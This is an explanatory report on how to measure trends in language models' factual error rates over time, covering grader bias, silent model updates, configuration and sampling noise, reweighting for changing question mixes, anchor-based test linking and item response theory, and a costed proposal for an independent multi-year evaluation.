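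The evidence that graders favor models from their own family is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders tended to score their own families higher, even after accounting for answer quality. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared graders with people and with graders from other families, and found no such preference in any of the three families it examined. Both studies used ratings of quality, which leave more room for taste than checking a short answer against a known one.

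The figures in *Blind Men and the Elephant* allow a rough check for favoritism in grading factual answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored itself 2.0 points higher than the human graders did, and scored the other three models 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. Any favoritism was therefore around a point, which could matter in a close ranking. It couldn't explain why GPT-6 Astra gave half as many wrong answers as Sol on AA-Omniscience, especially since a preference for OpenAI's models would help both.

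A grader can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's without favoring either family. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured graders' accuracy on answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This score is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction formula divides by this score, so small errors in it have large effects. Using one model's correction for both could therefore give a confident but wrong result about which model is more accurate. The graders did better on mathematics questions, where their accuracy differed less between the two models.

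A grader could distort a trend if newer models make subtler mistakes that it misses more often. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 5%, and the grader wrongly marks 3% of each model's correct answers as errors. It catches 80% of the older model's errors but only 60% of the newer one's, because they are more plausible. The observed error rate falls from 6.85% to 5.85%, even though the true rate hasn't changed. To rule this out, testers need people to check a sample of answers from each model.

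### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT. In the most famous result, from the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

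Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behavior had changed but found no evidence of lost ability. A model gets most of its abilities from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, but companies regularly use cheaper training to adjust how it responds.

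Chen and colleagues' revised version includes 500 composite numbers as well as 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, barely better than guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that called every number prime would have scored 50%, so the March version of GPT-4 must have labeled some composites correctly. Many of the composites were easy to recognize because they were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30. The March version could apparently spot the easy composites, but it didn't do the divisions needed for the hard ones.

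Much of the drop came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without the instruction, its accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The June version may therefore have kept abilities that the old prompt no longer brought out.

Someone who asked GPT-4 these questions in June was still more likely to get a false answer than in March. Because truthfulness depends on the answers a model gives, the decline was real for people who used that prompt, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had become less truthful in general. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved between March and June, while GPT-3.5 got worse.

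The comparison was possible only because OpenAI offered developers dated versions of both models. ChatGPT users had much less information about changes to the models. The programmer Simon Willison was skeptical that GPT-4 had deteriorated, but he thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023).

### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI now documents many of its updates, but a model's name can still cover several versions. From 6 August 2026, the day Artificial Analysis changed its grader, ChatGPT ran a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, did. OpenAI labels these versions "August" and "July" in its documentation, but a tester who records only "GPT-5.6 Sol" can't tell later which one gave the answers.

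OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the August version replaced, in May and June. In OpenAI's tests of disallowed content, the share of acceptable responses to difficult prompts about self-harm rose from 84% for the original version to 88% in May and 94% in June. For sexual content, it rose from 84% to 99% and then fell to 97%. These results show how much a model can change in a few months under the same name, though the tests don't measure factual errors.

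In an outside audit, the date and the product therefore matter as much as the model's name. If an auditor had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex in July and in ChatGPT in September, the change in its score would have reflected both a new model and a different product.

### Search, reasoning effort and fallback models

A chatbot's error rate is an average over the different ways it produces answers. Suppose a model errs on 2% of questions when it searches the web and 10% when it answers from memory. If it searches for half the questions, its error rate is 6%. If the company then makes it search for three quarters of them, the rate falls to 4%, although neither method has become more accurate. Search results also change as people publish and correct web pages, so the error rate can shift even if the company changes nothing.

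Fallback models have a similar effect. If the main model errs on 10% of questions and a weaker one, which handles a tenth of them, errs on 30%, the overall rate is 12%. If a busy period or a stricter safety filter raises the weaker model's share to a fifth, the overall rate rises to 14%. The effect also depends on which questions the company diverts, so a filter that reacts mainly to medical questions could change the score on a health test a great deal without affecting the score on a history test. Claude Fable 5.2 tops AA-Omniscience in a configuration with a fallback, so a change in the filter could alter its result without any change to Fable itself.

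Reasoning effort increasingly depends on the user. The August update gave paying subscribers a slider that sets how much effort ChatGPT puts into a response, so two people can ask the same model the same question and get answers of different quality. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest effort available in the product, which it considers representative of most use, and its capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but comparing a low-effort score from one release with a high-effort score from the next can't show a trend.

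Even a tester with one policy for all models ends up using different settings. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 for models that don't reason and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value. It lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. These rules are fair because they let each model work as intended, but the test settings change when a developer changes its recommendation.

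Testers who want to compare models often remove parts of the product. When Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a test about long documents, it extracts the text itself instead of using the AI companies' PDF tools. Those tools can introduce differences unrelated to the model. Surge AI, which created the test, uses the companies' tools and a different grader, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis's approach is better for finding out whether a model has improved, while Surge's is closer to what happens when someone uploads a document to a chatbot.

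### When companies withdraw old models

The cleanest way to separate these effects is to rerun the old and new models with the same questions, settings and grader. This becomes impossible once a company withdraws the old model, unless someone has preserved it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its date-stamped model versions available for only a few months.

A tester who has saved a model's answers can have a new grader mark them, or correct a faulty reference answer and recalculate the score. But saved answers don't show how the old model would have answered new questions, how it would have done with search, or how much its score varied between runs. An outsider who doubts a company's figure for a withdrawn model can only check the company's records, if the company kept them and will share them.

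### The same question on another day

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Full Fact's daily questions revealed a few such cases in public chatbots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that measures this inconsistency, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The test has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

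The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But to pass a group of four questions, a model has to answer all of them correctly across repeated attempts, and these five passed only 86% of the groups on average. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

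Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Someone who relies on a chatbot for many small facts faces a similar risk that at least one is wrong.

The test is only indirect evidence about truthfulness, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. It also favors newer models, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had got wrong in four attempts. But the same design would work well for factual questions. Asking each question several times, in several wordings, would separate facts a model reliably gets right from those it gets right only sometimes.

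### How large a change has to be

Repeated runs also show how much a score varies by chance. Suppose a model taking a 1,000-question test always gets 800 right and 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its error rate averages 15%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs. If two such models take the test once each, their scores will differ by up to about 1.4 points in 95% of cases, even though neither is better. Averaging four runs for each model halves this to 0.7 points. A difference has to be larger than this to be evidence of a trend on these questions.

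A claim about similar questions in general needs a wider margin, because a different 1,000 questions might have suited one of the models better. If each model answered its own random set, the margin would be about three points. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the margin. Repeating the questions does not make them more representative, as with Full Fact's daily questions, or correct a biased grader. In the example at the start of this section, the observed rate would still rise from 6.85% to 7.70% even with a thousand runs.

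With only a few runs, chance can also decide which model ranks first. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, propose estimating each model's underlying chance of success and reporting a range of plausible values. If a model answers a question correctly four times out of four, and we assume nothing beforehand, its chance of being right could plausibly be as low as 55%. On Humanity's First Exam, which has 136 groups of questions, the leader's score of 92.4% has a margin of error of between four and five points.

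OpenAI's accuracy figure for o3 on SimpleQA rose by five points between April and August 2025. By the same arithmetic, two full runs would differ by more than about two points only one time in twenty, even if o3 had a 50% chance of answering each of the 4,326 questions correctly, which would make its score as variable as possible. The rise is therefore almost certainly not chance, so the model behind the name, its configuration or the grading must have changed. The one-point lead of gpt-5-thinking over o3 in August is small enough to be chance.

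## Comparing scores when the questions change

Testers who keep the same grader and settings for years still have to replace their questions. Models eventually answer some of them almost perfectly, others leak into training data, and some answers go out of date. People also start asking chatbots about new things. To track error rates over a long period, testers therefore have to connect scores on different questions. Statisticians who track prices and children's reading have worked on this problem for decades.

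### How a change in the question mix can hide an improvement

Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and 80% of the questions people ask are easy. A year later both error rates have fallen by a quarter, but hard questions now make up 40% of the total instead of 20%.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on easy questions | 2% | 1.5% |
| Error rate on hard questions | 20% | 15% |
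| Mix of easy and hard questions | 80 to 20 | 60 to 40 |
| Overall error rate | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Overall error rate at the year-one mix | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Overall error rate at the year-two mix | 9.2% | 6.9% |

The overall error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often people ask each kind of question. It rises by almost a quarter, although the chatbot has improved on both kinds. When the year-two results are reweighted to the year-one mix of questions, the rate falls from 5.6% to 4.2%.

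The 6.9% is still the figure that shows how often people receive false answers, but the reweighted figure is better evidence of whether the chatbot has become more reliable. The two figures can easily move in opposite directions, because people may ask harder questions once they see that the chatbot has improved.

Statisticians who compile a consumer price index face the same problem. If households buy more steak and less bread, their bills go up even if no price has changed, so statisticians work out what a fixed basket of goods would cost in both years. They can use the first year's basket or the second's, just as a tester can use either year's mix of questions. In the table, the choice of mix doesn't affect the percentage fall, because both error rates fell by a quarter. But if the rate on easy questions had halved and the rate on hard ones had stayed at 20%, the overall rate would have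 fallen by 14% with the year-one mix and by only 7% with the year-two mix. A tester can publish both figures to avoid appearing to pick the better one.

Baskets of goods go out of date, so statistical offices update them and chain the yearly changes together. Testers can do the same with error rates if they compare each year with the next on the same mix of questions. A 25% fall followed by a 10% fall gives a total fall of 32.5%, though this is exact only if the size of each improvement doesn't depend on the mix.

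The Intelligence Index is also a basket, made of tests instead of goods. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the index's largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, and then removed that test in version 5.0. An evaluator can run an old model on the new tests if the model is still available, but a statistical office can't collect a 2019 price for a product that shops didn't sell that year.

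Reweighting corrects for a shift from easy subjects to hard ones, but not for a shift to harder questions within a subject. If people stop asking what a tax allowance is and start asking how it applies to their second home, a tester who sorts questions by subject will count both as tax questions. Reweighting also can't supply a year-one error rate for a kind of question that nobody asked in year one.

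### How people's questions have shifted

The mix of requests can change a lot within a year. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, used language models to classify a large sample of messages. Between July 2024 and July 2025, requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of messages. Writing tasks fell from 36% to 24%, and technical help, such as programming, fell from 12% to about 5%. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found smaller shifts among Claude's users over about eight months. Educational tasks rose from 9.3% to 12.4% of the total, and scientific tasks rose from 6.3% to 7.2%.

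The shift toward information requests alone could noticeably change an average error rate. If 8% of replies to such requests contained a factual error, compared with 2% of all other replies, the overall rate would have risen by about a fifth over the year, from 2.8% to 3.4%, without any change in the model. But these categories describe what people want from a chatbot, not how difficult their questions are, so reweighting by them would correct only part of the shift.

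### Anchor questions and anchor models

When a test gets new questions, something else has to stay the same so that testers can link the old scores to the new ones. Whatever stays the same is called an anchor.

Testers can keep some of the old questions as anchors. If a new model does better on these than an old model did, the new questions can't be the reason. Testers have to keep the anchors private, because a leaked anchor raises the estimated ability of every later model. They also have to look for anchors with unusual results. If newer models suddenly do far better on one anchor than on similar questions, it may have leaked. If they all start to fail it, the correct answer may have changed.

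The other option is to keep some of the models and run them on both versions. This works because a language model whose weights stay fixed doesn't learn anything between the two tests, whereas schoolchildren would.

Suppose model X scores 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one, while model Y has taken only the new test and scored 75%. The simplest way to estimate Y's score on the old test is to add the 20-point difference between X's scores, which gives 95%. But the same method would give a model that scored 85% on the new test an impossible 105% on the old one. Using odds avoids this problem. X's odds of a right answer are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1.5 to 1 on the new one, or 2.67 times as high on the old test. Y's odds on the new test are 3 to 1. Multiplying them by 2.67 gives Y estimated odds of 8 to 1 on the old test, or a score of 89%.

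Old models make poor anchors if the new questions are about recent events, because their training data ends too early. The new test then looks harder than it is, and the link overstates newer models' scores. The same happens if testers choose the new questions because the anchor models got them wrong. Testers can avoid the first problem by basing the link only on questions about facts that predate all the anchor models.

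Anchor models are especially useful for tests that replace all their questions. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking test that takes its claims from the latest news every month, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The first round, in November 2025, had 4,392 claims about 737 events. A language model wrote the claims and people checked them. The tested models received evidence about each claim and had to label the claim real, fake or ambiguous. In one mode, "ambiguous" is the correct label whenever the evidence isn't sufficient to decide.

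"Ambiguous" was the correct label for 84% of the claims given only the evidence available three days before an event made the headlines, and for 34% given evidence up to three days afterwards. A program that labeled every claim ambiguous would therefore have scored 50 percentage points lower on the second set. A month with many unresolved stories could favor cautious models in the same way, so two monthly scores may not be comparable even if Xu and colleagues write the questions by the same method each time.

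Testing an anchor model in every round would help reveal such differences. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B scored highest in the first round, at 72.4%, and testers can keep a copy because its weights are public. If the same copy scored 65% a year later, the new claims would probably be harder. The model's age should matter less than in a closed-book test because LiveFact supplies the evidence.

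### Item response theory

Educational testers often link tests with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

- θ (theta) is the ability of the test taker, here a language model.
- b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale as ability.
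- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.
- exp is the exponential function.

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. If a is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the question is a poor measure of ability.

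A program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the right and wrong answers. The models don't need to have answered the same questions, as long as enough shared questions or shared models connect them. The calculation for X and Y is the simplest case, in which a is 1 and all the questions within a test are equally difficult.

The answers alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves θ − b unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every discrimination a. Testers therefore have to fix the scale by convention, and changing the convention can shift the scores in a way that looks like a trend.

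Artificial Analysis scores models on GDPval-AA with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Version 2 set human performance at 1000. Version 2.1 instead sets one DeepSeek model at 1600 and calculates the ratings in a new way. Artificial Analysis says the ratings shifted but the ranking stayed largely the same. Anyone who compared one model's old rating with another's new one would mistake this shift for a difference in ability.

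Testers also need to link the new test to the old one before models get nearly every question on the old one right. A model that gets 98% of the questions right has odds of 49 to 1 of answering correctly, and one that gets 99% right has odds of 99 to 1. On a test of 100 questions, one mistake more or less can therefore roughly halve or double the estimated odds.

### The reading scores of 1986

A famous warning about small changes to a test comes from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of students aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1986, reading scores appeared to have dropped steeply in only two years among students aged 9 and 17, while the 13-year-olds had improved slightly.

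NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, didn't believe it. He argued that everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Test publishers and state officials had seen nothing similar. The investigators even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the students.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes in the assessment process might be responsible for the anomaly but couldn't estimate their effect from the existing data.

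A government panel blamed the changes for the decline. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP held the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the previous one and asked students more background questions. Because the gap between low and high scores had widened, the panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker students most. One of its 15 members, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a shift away from phonics.

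In 1988, as an experiment, NAEP gave the 1984 version of its test to some students and the 1986 version to others. Statisticians call this a bridge. If similar groups take the two versions at the same time, a difference between their average scores must come from the test or from chance.

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990) that most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, as Rothman reported in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Chall's explanation does not fit this quick recovery well, because schools are unlikely to have changed how they teach reading and changed back within four years. But Zwick and colleagues did not think the results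 were fully understood, and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its published trend.

The change in the test also affected the age groups differently. The 9- and 17-year-olds seemed to have got much worse and the 13-year-olds slightly better, but all three groups had apparently declined a little. Adding the same number of points to every group's 1986 score would therefore not have corrected the series.

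Zwick and colleagues summed up their advice as "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-term trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments. This advice is hard to follow when a test needs to be modernized, so NAEP runs two tests. When it redesigned the assessment in 1984, it kept a scaled-back version of the original, called the Long-Term Trend, according to the National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP's policy.

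For language models, the order of the questions usually doesn't matter, because testers can send each question separately. But the instructions given with a question matter a great deal, as Epoch AI found when it began telling models to guess. Zwick (1992) writes in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* that the reading anomaly made NAEP much more cautious about "seemingly insubstantial changes". Rewording a prompt is such a change, and testers can measure its effect by running the same models with both wordings.

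### From AA-Omniscience v1 to v1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original AA-Omniscience of Jackson and colleagues with v1.1, which is half as long. The company removed the published questions and the saturated ones, added new ones and repaired some that were ambiguous or wrong. It then tested a subset of models on v1.1, so these models can serve as anchors for comparing scores between the two versions. Artificial Analysis had switched to its current grader in August, so the same grader was used in the last weeks of the original version and for v1.1.

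Most models have a lower net score on v1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new dataset and not to a decline in the models. Dropping saturated questions can lower the net score, but it doesn't affect every measure. The table shows one model's results before and after the tester removes 200 of the questions it got right. The model originally got 600 of 1,000 questions right, got 200 wrong and abstained on 200.

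| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 40 | 25 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 25% | 33% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of everything not answered correctly) | 50% | 50% |

The hallucination rate is calculated without correct answers, so if removing saturated questions had been the only change, models that could answer those questions should have had the same rate on both versions. GPT-6 Astra's rate was nearly the same, at 51.3% on the original version and 49.8% on v1.1, but the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15.1% to 4.3%.

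A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance on a test of 3,000 questions. One possible cause is the repair of faulty questions. A cautious model gives few wrong answers, so faulty reference answers may account for a large share of the answers marked wrong. For example, a cautious model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right and 60 wrong, while a bolder one gets 600 right and 205 wrong, with both abstaining on the rest. If 45 of each model's wrong answers are really correct, repairing the questions lowers the cautious model's hallucination rate from 15% to about 4%, but the bolder one's only from 51% to 45%.

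This would explain why Argon's rate fell so much more than Astra's. It wouldn't fully explain why Astra's hardly moved, unless the new questions pushed it back up by several points. Argon's settings may also have differed between the two runs. Artificial Analysis could narrow down the cause by comparing how each model answered the unchanged questions in both runs. If Argon did equally well on these both times, the new and repaired questions would account for the fall. If it did much better the second time, the model or its settings had probably changed.

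Whatever the cause, no single constant converts scores on the old version to scores on the new one. Astra's rate of wrong answers fell by 1.5 percentage points and Argon's by 10.8. The new rate is 97% of the old one for Astra and 28% for Argon. The odds of a wrong answer also changed by different factors, 0.94 for Astra and 0.25 for Argon.

This matters most for models that nobody can retest. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 38% on the original version. If that rate changed by the same ratio as Astra's, it would be about 37% on v1.1. With Argon's ratio, it would be about 11%. More anchor models would narrow this range, particularly models that abstain about as often as GPT-4o.

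The ranking of the two models is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. Argon has the lower hallucination rate on both versions, but Astra's rate is about three times Argon's on the original version and almost twelve times Argon's on v1.1.

Claude Fable 5.2's net score on v1.1 is 23 points higher than the best net score on the original version, but this difference doesn't measure progress because the scores come from different versions. Most models score lower on v1.1, so the difference probably understates how far Fable 5.2 is ahead of the earlier leader, unless Fable 5.2 is one of the exceptions. Vectara's move to longer articles is harder to interpret because Vectara also changed the instructions and the rules for refusals.

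### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a similar method to link many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, introduced in 2025, applies the formula from item response theory to whole tests instead of single questions. Each test has a difficulty (like b) and a slope (like a), and each model has a capability score (like θ). Epoch searches for the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores on all the tests.

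Models that took both an older and a newer test link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be scored on the same scale even if they have no tests in common. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It needs two fixed models because one would leave the size of a point undefined.

The index gives each model a single capability score, which works well if models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others. Ren and colleagues' capability score showed that this is largely true of general ability.

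Accuracy scores on tests of factual knowledge could probably be linked in the same way, because several vendors' models have been tested on SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience. This would create a common scale for what models can recall, which could continue after any one of these tests saturates. The link would have to account for the tests' different instructions about guessing.

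### Separate scales for knowledge and abstention

Hallucination rates fit a single scale much less well, because even a tiny model such as LFM3-1.7B can have one of the lowest rates. If Epoch added this measure to its index, the fitted slope might be close to zero, in which case the measure would hardly affect any model's score. A model that learned to abstain instead of guessing would then become more truthful without rising on the index.

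A truthfulness index would therefore need at least two numbers per model. Let K be the share of questions that the model gets right when told to guess, and A the share of the remaining questions on which it abstains in an ordinary run. The share of all questions answered wrongly is then approximately

(1 − K) × (1 − A).

The experiment by Kalai and colleagues, who ran the SimpleQA questions with and without an invitation to guess, makes it possible to estimate both numbers for two OpenAI models:

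| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right when told to guess (K) | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Wrong in the ordinary run | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Abstention on questions it can't answer (A) | about 4% | about 73% |

The two models would score almost the same on knowledge but very differently on abstention. The estimate is rough, because a model may guess correctly by luck or answer the same question differently in the two runs. GPT-5-mini's caution also led it to abstain on some questions it could have answered. The estimate leaves this out, but a third score could measure how often it happens.

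Each of these traits could have its own item response model. For abstention, a question's "difficulty" would be how likely it is to draw a guess from a model that doesn't know the answer, which is different from how hard the fact is to know. On HalluHard's short questions, models declined more often when asked about invented things than about real but obscure ones, although they knew little about either. A new version of a test could therefore test knowledge at the same difficulty and still produce more wrong answers. Testers would need anchors for both kinds of difficulty.

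An abstention scale would probably be less stable than a knowledge scale. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when it was invited to guess, so the anchor runs would have to use exactly the same wording every time. Tests with documents might need another scale, since Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than its predecessor but was worse at keeping to a source.

Testers can check any such link by hiding a known score and predicting it from the others. If the prediction errors are larger than the improvement they want to measure, the link is too inaccurate to establish a trend. With GPT-6 Astra as the only anchor, the odds method would have predicted a hallucination rate of about 14% for Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience v1.1, when the actual rate was 4.3%.

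## What outsiders would need to check a trend over several years

Outsiders could repair or avoid most breaks in the series if they had private questions, a grader that stays available, the old models and the saved answers. As of late 2026, all of these exist somewhere, but mostly for other purposes, and no organization has combined them to measure factual errors across vendors over the long run.

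An outside evaluator could measure this in rounds, say two a year for five years. In each round, the evaluator would put the same questions to every vendor's current models and to a selection of old ones.

### A private question bank

Each round would use 4,000 questions from a private bank. Of these, 1,000 would be anchors, repeated in every round, and 3,000 would be new. After each round, the evaluator would publish the new questions with their reference answers so that anyone could check them for mistakes, and would never use them for official scores again. Ten rounds would take 31,000 questions, about seven times as many as SimpleQA has.

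An evaluator who tests a model through a company's ordinary interface gives the company a copy of the private questions. A contract can forbid the company to keep them or train on them, but outsiders can hardly verify that it complies. To look for signs of training, they can withhold a random subset of the questions from each company. If the company's later models do much better on the questions it had already received than on those it hadn't, it has probably trained on the ones it received. Because the withheld questions were chosen at random, a large gap is unlikely to come from a difference in difficulty.

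Another solution is for companies to submit their models to whoever holds the questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a program like this, in which it tests the models on data that it doesn't release (NIST, 2026). The program launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, the first tests cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and language tasks are to follow. NIST tests only technology that its owner has voluntarily submitted, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

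### How many questions a round needs

The number of questions depends on how small a change the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the old model errs on 5% of questions and the new one on 4%, and each answers its own random set. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 follows from the chosen 80% and 5%.

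Fewer questions are enough if both models answer the same ones, because only the questions that exactly one model gets wrong affect the difference between them. If d is the share of such questions, the formula becomes approximately

n = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)².

| Error rates to tell apart | Conditions | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% | Separate questions | 6,700 |
| 5% and 4% | Same questions; both models err on 2% of them | 3,900 |
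| 5% and 4% | Same questions; both models err on 3% of them | 2,350 |
| 5% and 4% | Separate questions; grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of true answers | 16,000 |
| 5% and 2.6% | Separate questions | 950 |

A round of 4,000 shared questions could therefore detect a fall from 5% to 4% if the grader is accurate. Detecting the same fall in medicine or law alone would take that many questions in each field. The questions should also come from many sources. If the evaluator took five from each web page, and a model's errors on questions from the same page had a correlation of 0.1, the round would need 40% more questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) published statistical models for NIST that separate such sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty.

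If errors fall by a fifth every year, they go from 5% to about 2.6% in three years, and outsiders can confirm that decline with fewer than 1,000 questions, as the last row of the table shows. Confirming a single year's decline takes about seven times as many. Over several years, an unnoticed change in the test is a larger danger than having too few questions.

### What it would cost

Running the models is probably the cheap part. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public archive of more than 200,000 test results and estimates that repeating the runs behind them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which works out at between 50 cents and 5 dollars per result. The estimate is conservative and leaves out repeated runs and models that reason at length, either of which could raise it a great deal. The table therefore assumes 4 cents per answer, including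 automatic grading, or $160 for one run of 4,000 questions. Its prices for human work are rough guesses.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking questions | 31,000 questions at $40 | $1,240,000 |
| Running and grading models | 30 models or configurations, 4 runs per round, 10 rounds | $192,000 |
| Human checks of the grader | 500 answers per configuration and round at $5 | $750,000 |
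| Total | | $2,182,000 |

Human work makes up more than nine tenths of the total. The total excludes management, office costs, web search fees, and tests in which people type questions into the finished products. The 15,000 human checks in each round would measure the grader's overall accuracy closely, but the 500 for each configuration would reveal only large differences in how well it grades particular models.

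### Measures that every vendor reports

Evaluators can run their own tests on public models, but only companies can report on unreleased versions and private traffic. Readers could compare those reports if every company published the same few counts. For short questions, companies would count right, partly right, wrong and unattempted answers. For long answers, they would count all claims, false claims and responses with at least one false claim. They would give each count with and without search, and name the question set, grader, reasoning effort and model version.

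Published results rarely include all the settings an outsider would need to repeat the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analyzed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the publisher left out at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers gave none of these settings, and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

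Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-test pairs had results from only one party, so nobody had publicly confirmed those scores. They could compare the same measure across organizations in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

An outside site, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, indexes 28 of the companies' documents so that readers can compare what they disclose, but it can't supply a measure that a company left out. Official guidance doesn't supply one either. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft practices for companies to adopt voluntarily. A document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results.

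Vendors would optimize for any measures they had to report. This is partly desirable, since a vendor that reduces wrong answers without losing right ones has made its model more truthful. Reporting the number of both right and wrong answers also shows when a vendor has reduced errors only by making its model abstain more. But a vendor could train its model on imitations of the official questions, and testing it on new questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

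The evaluator could keep a smaller set of tests secret, including their format, and publish only the results. One test might require long explanations, and another might contain false premises. If models made fewer errors on the official questions but just as many on the secret tests, readers would know that the improvement was narrow. However, nobody else could check the secret tests until the evaluator retired them.

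### Registering the measure before the results

An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find one that improved. Registration prevents this by having the evaluator file a dated plan before a model comes out. The plan fixes the instructions, the grader, the main measure and how unusable answers will be handled. Reuel and colleagues looked for links to such plans in the records of 635 tests and found none.

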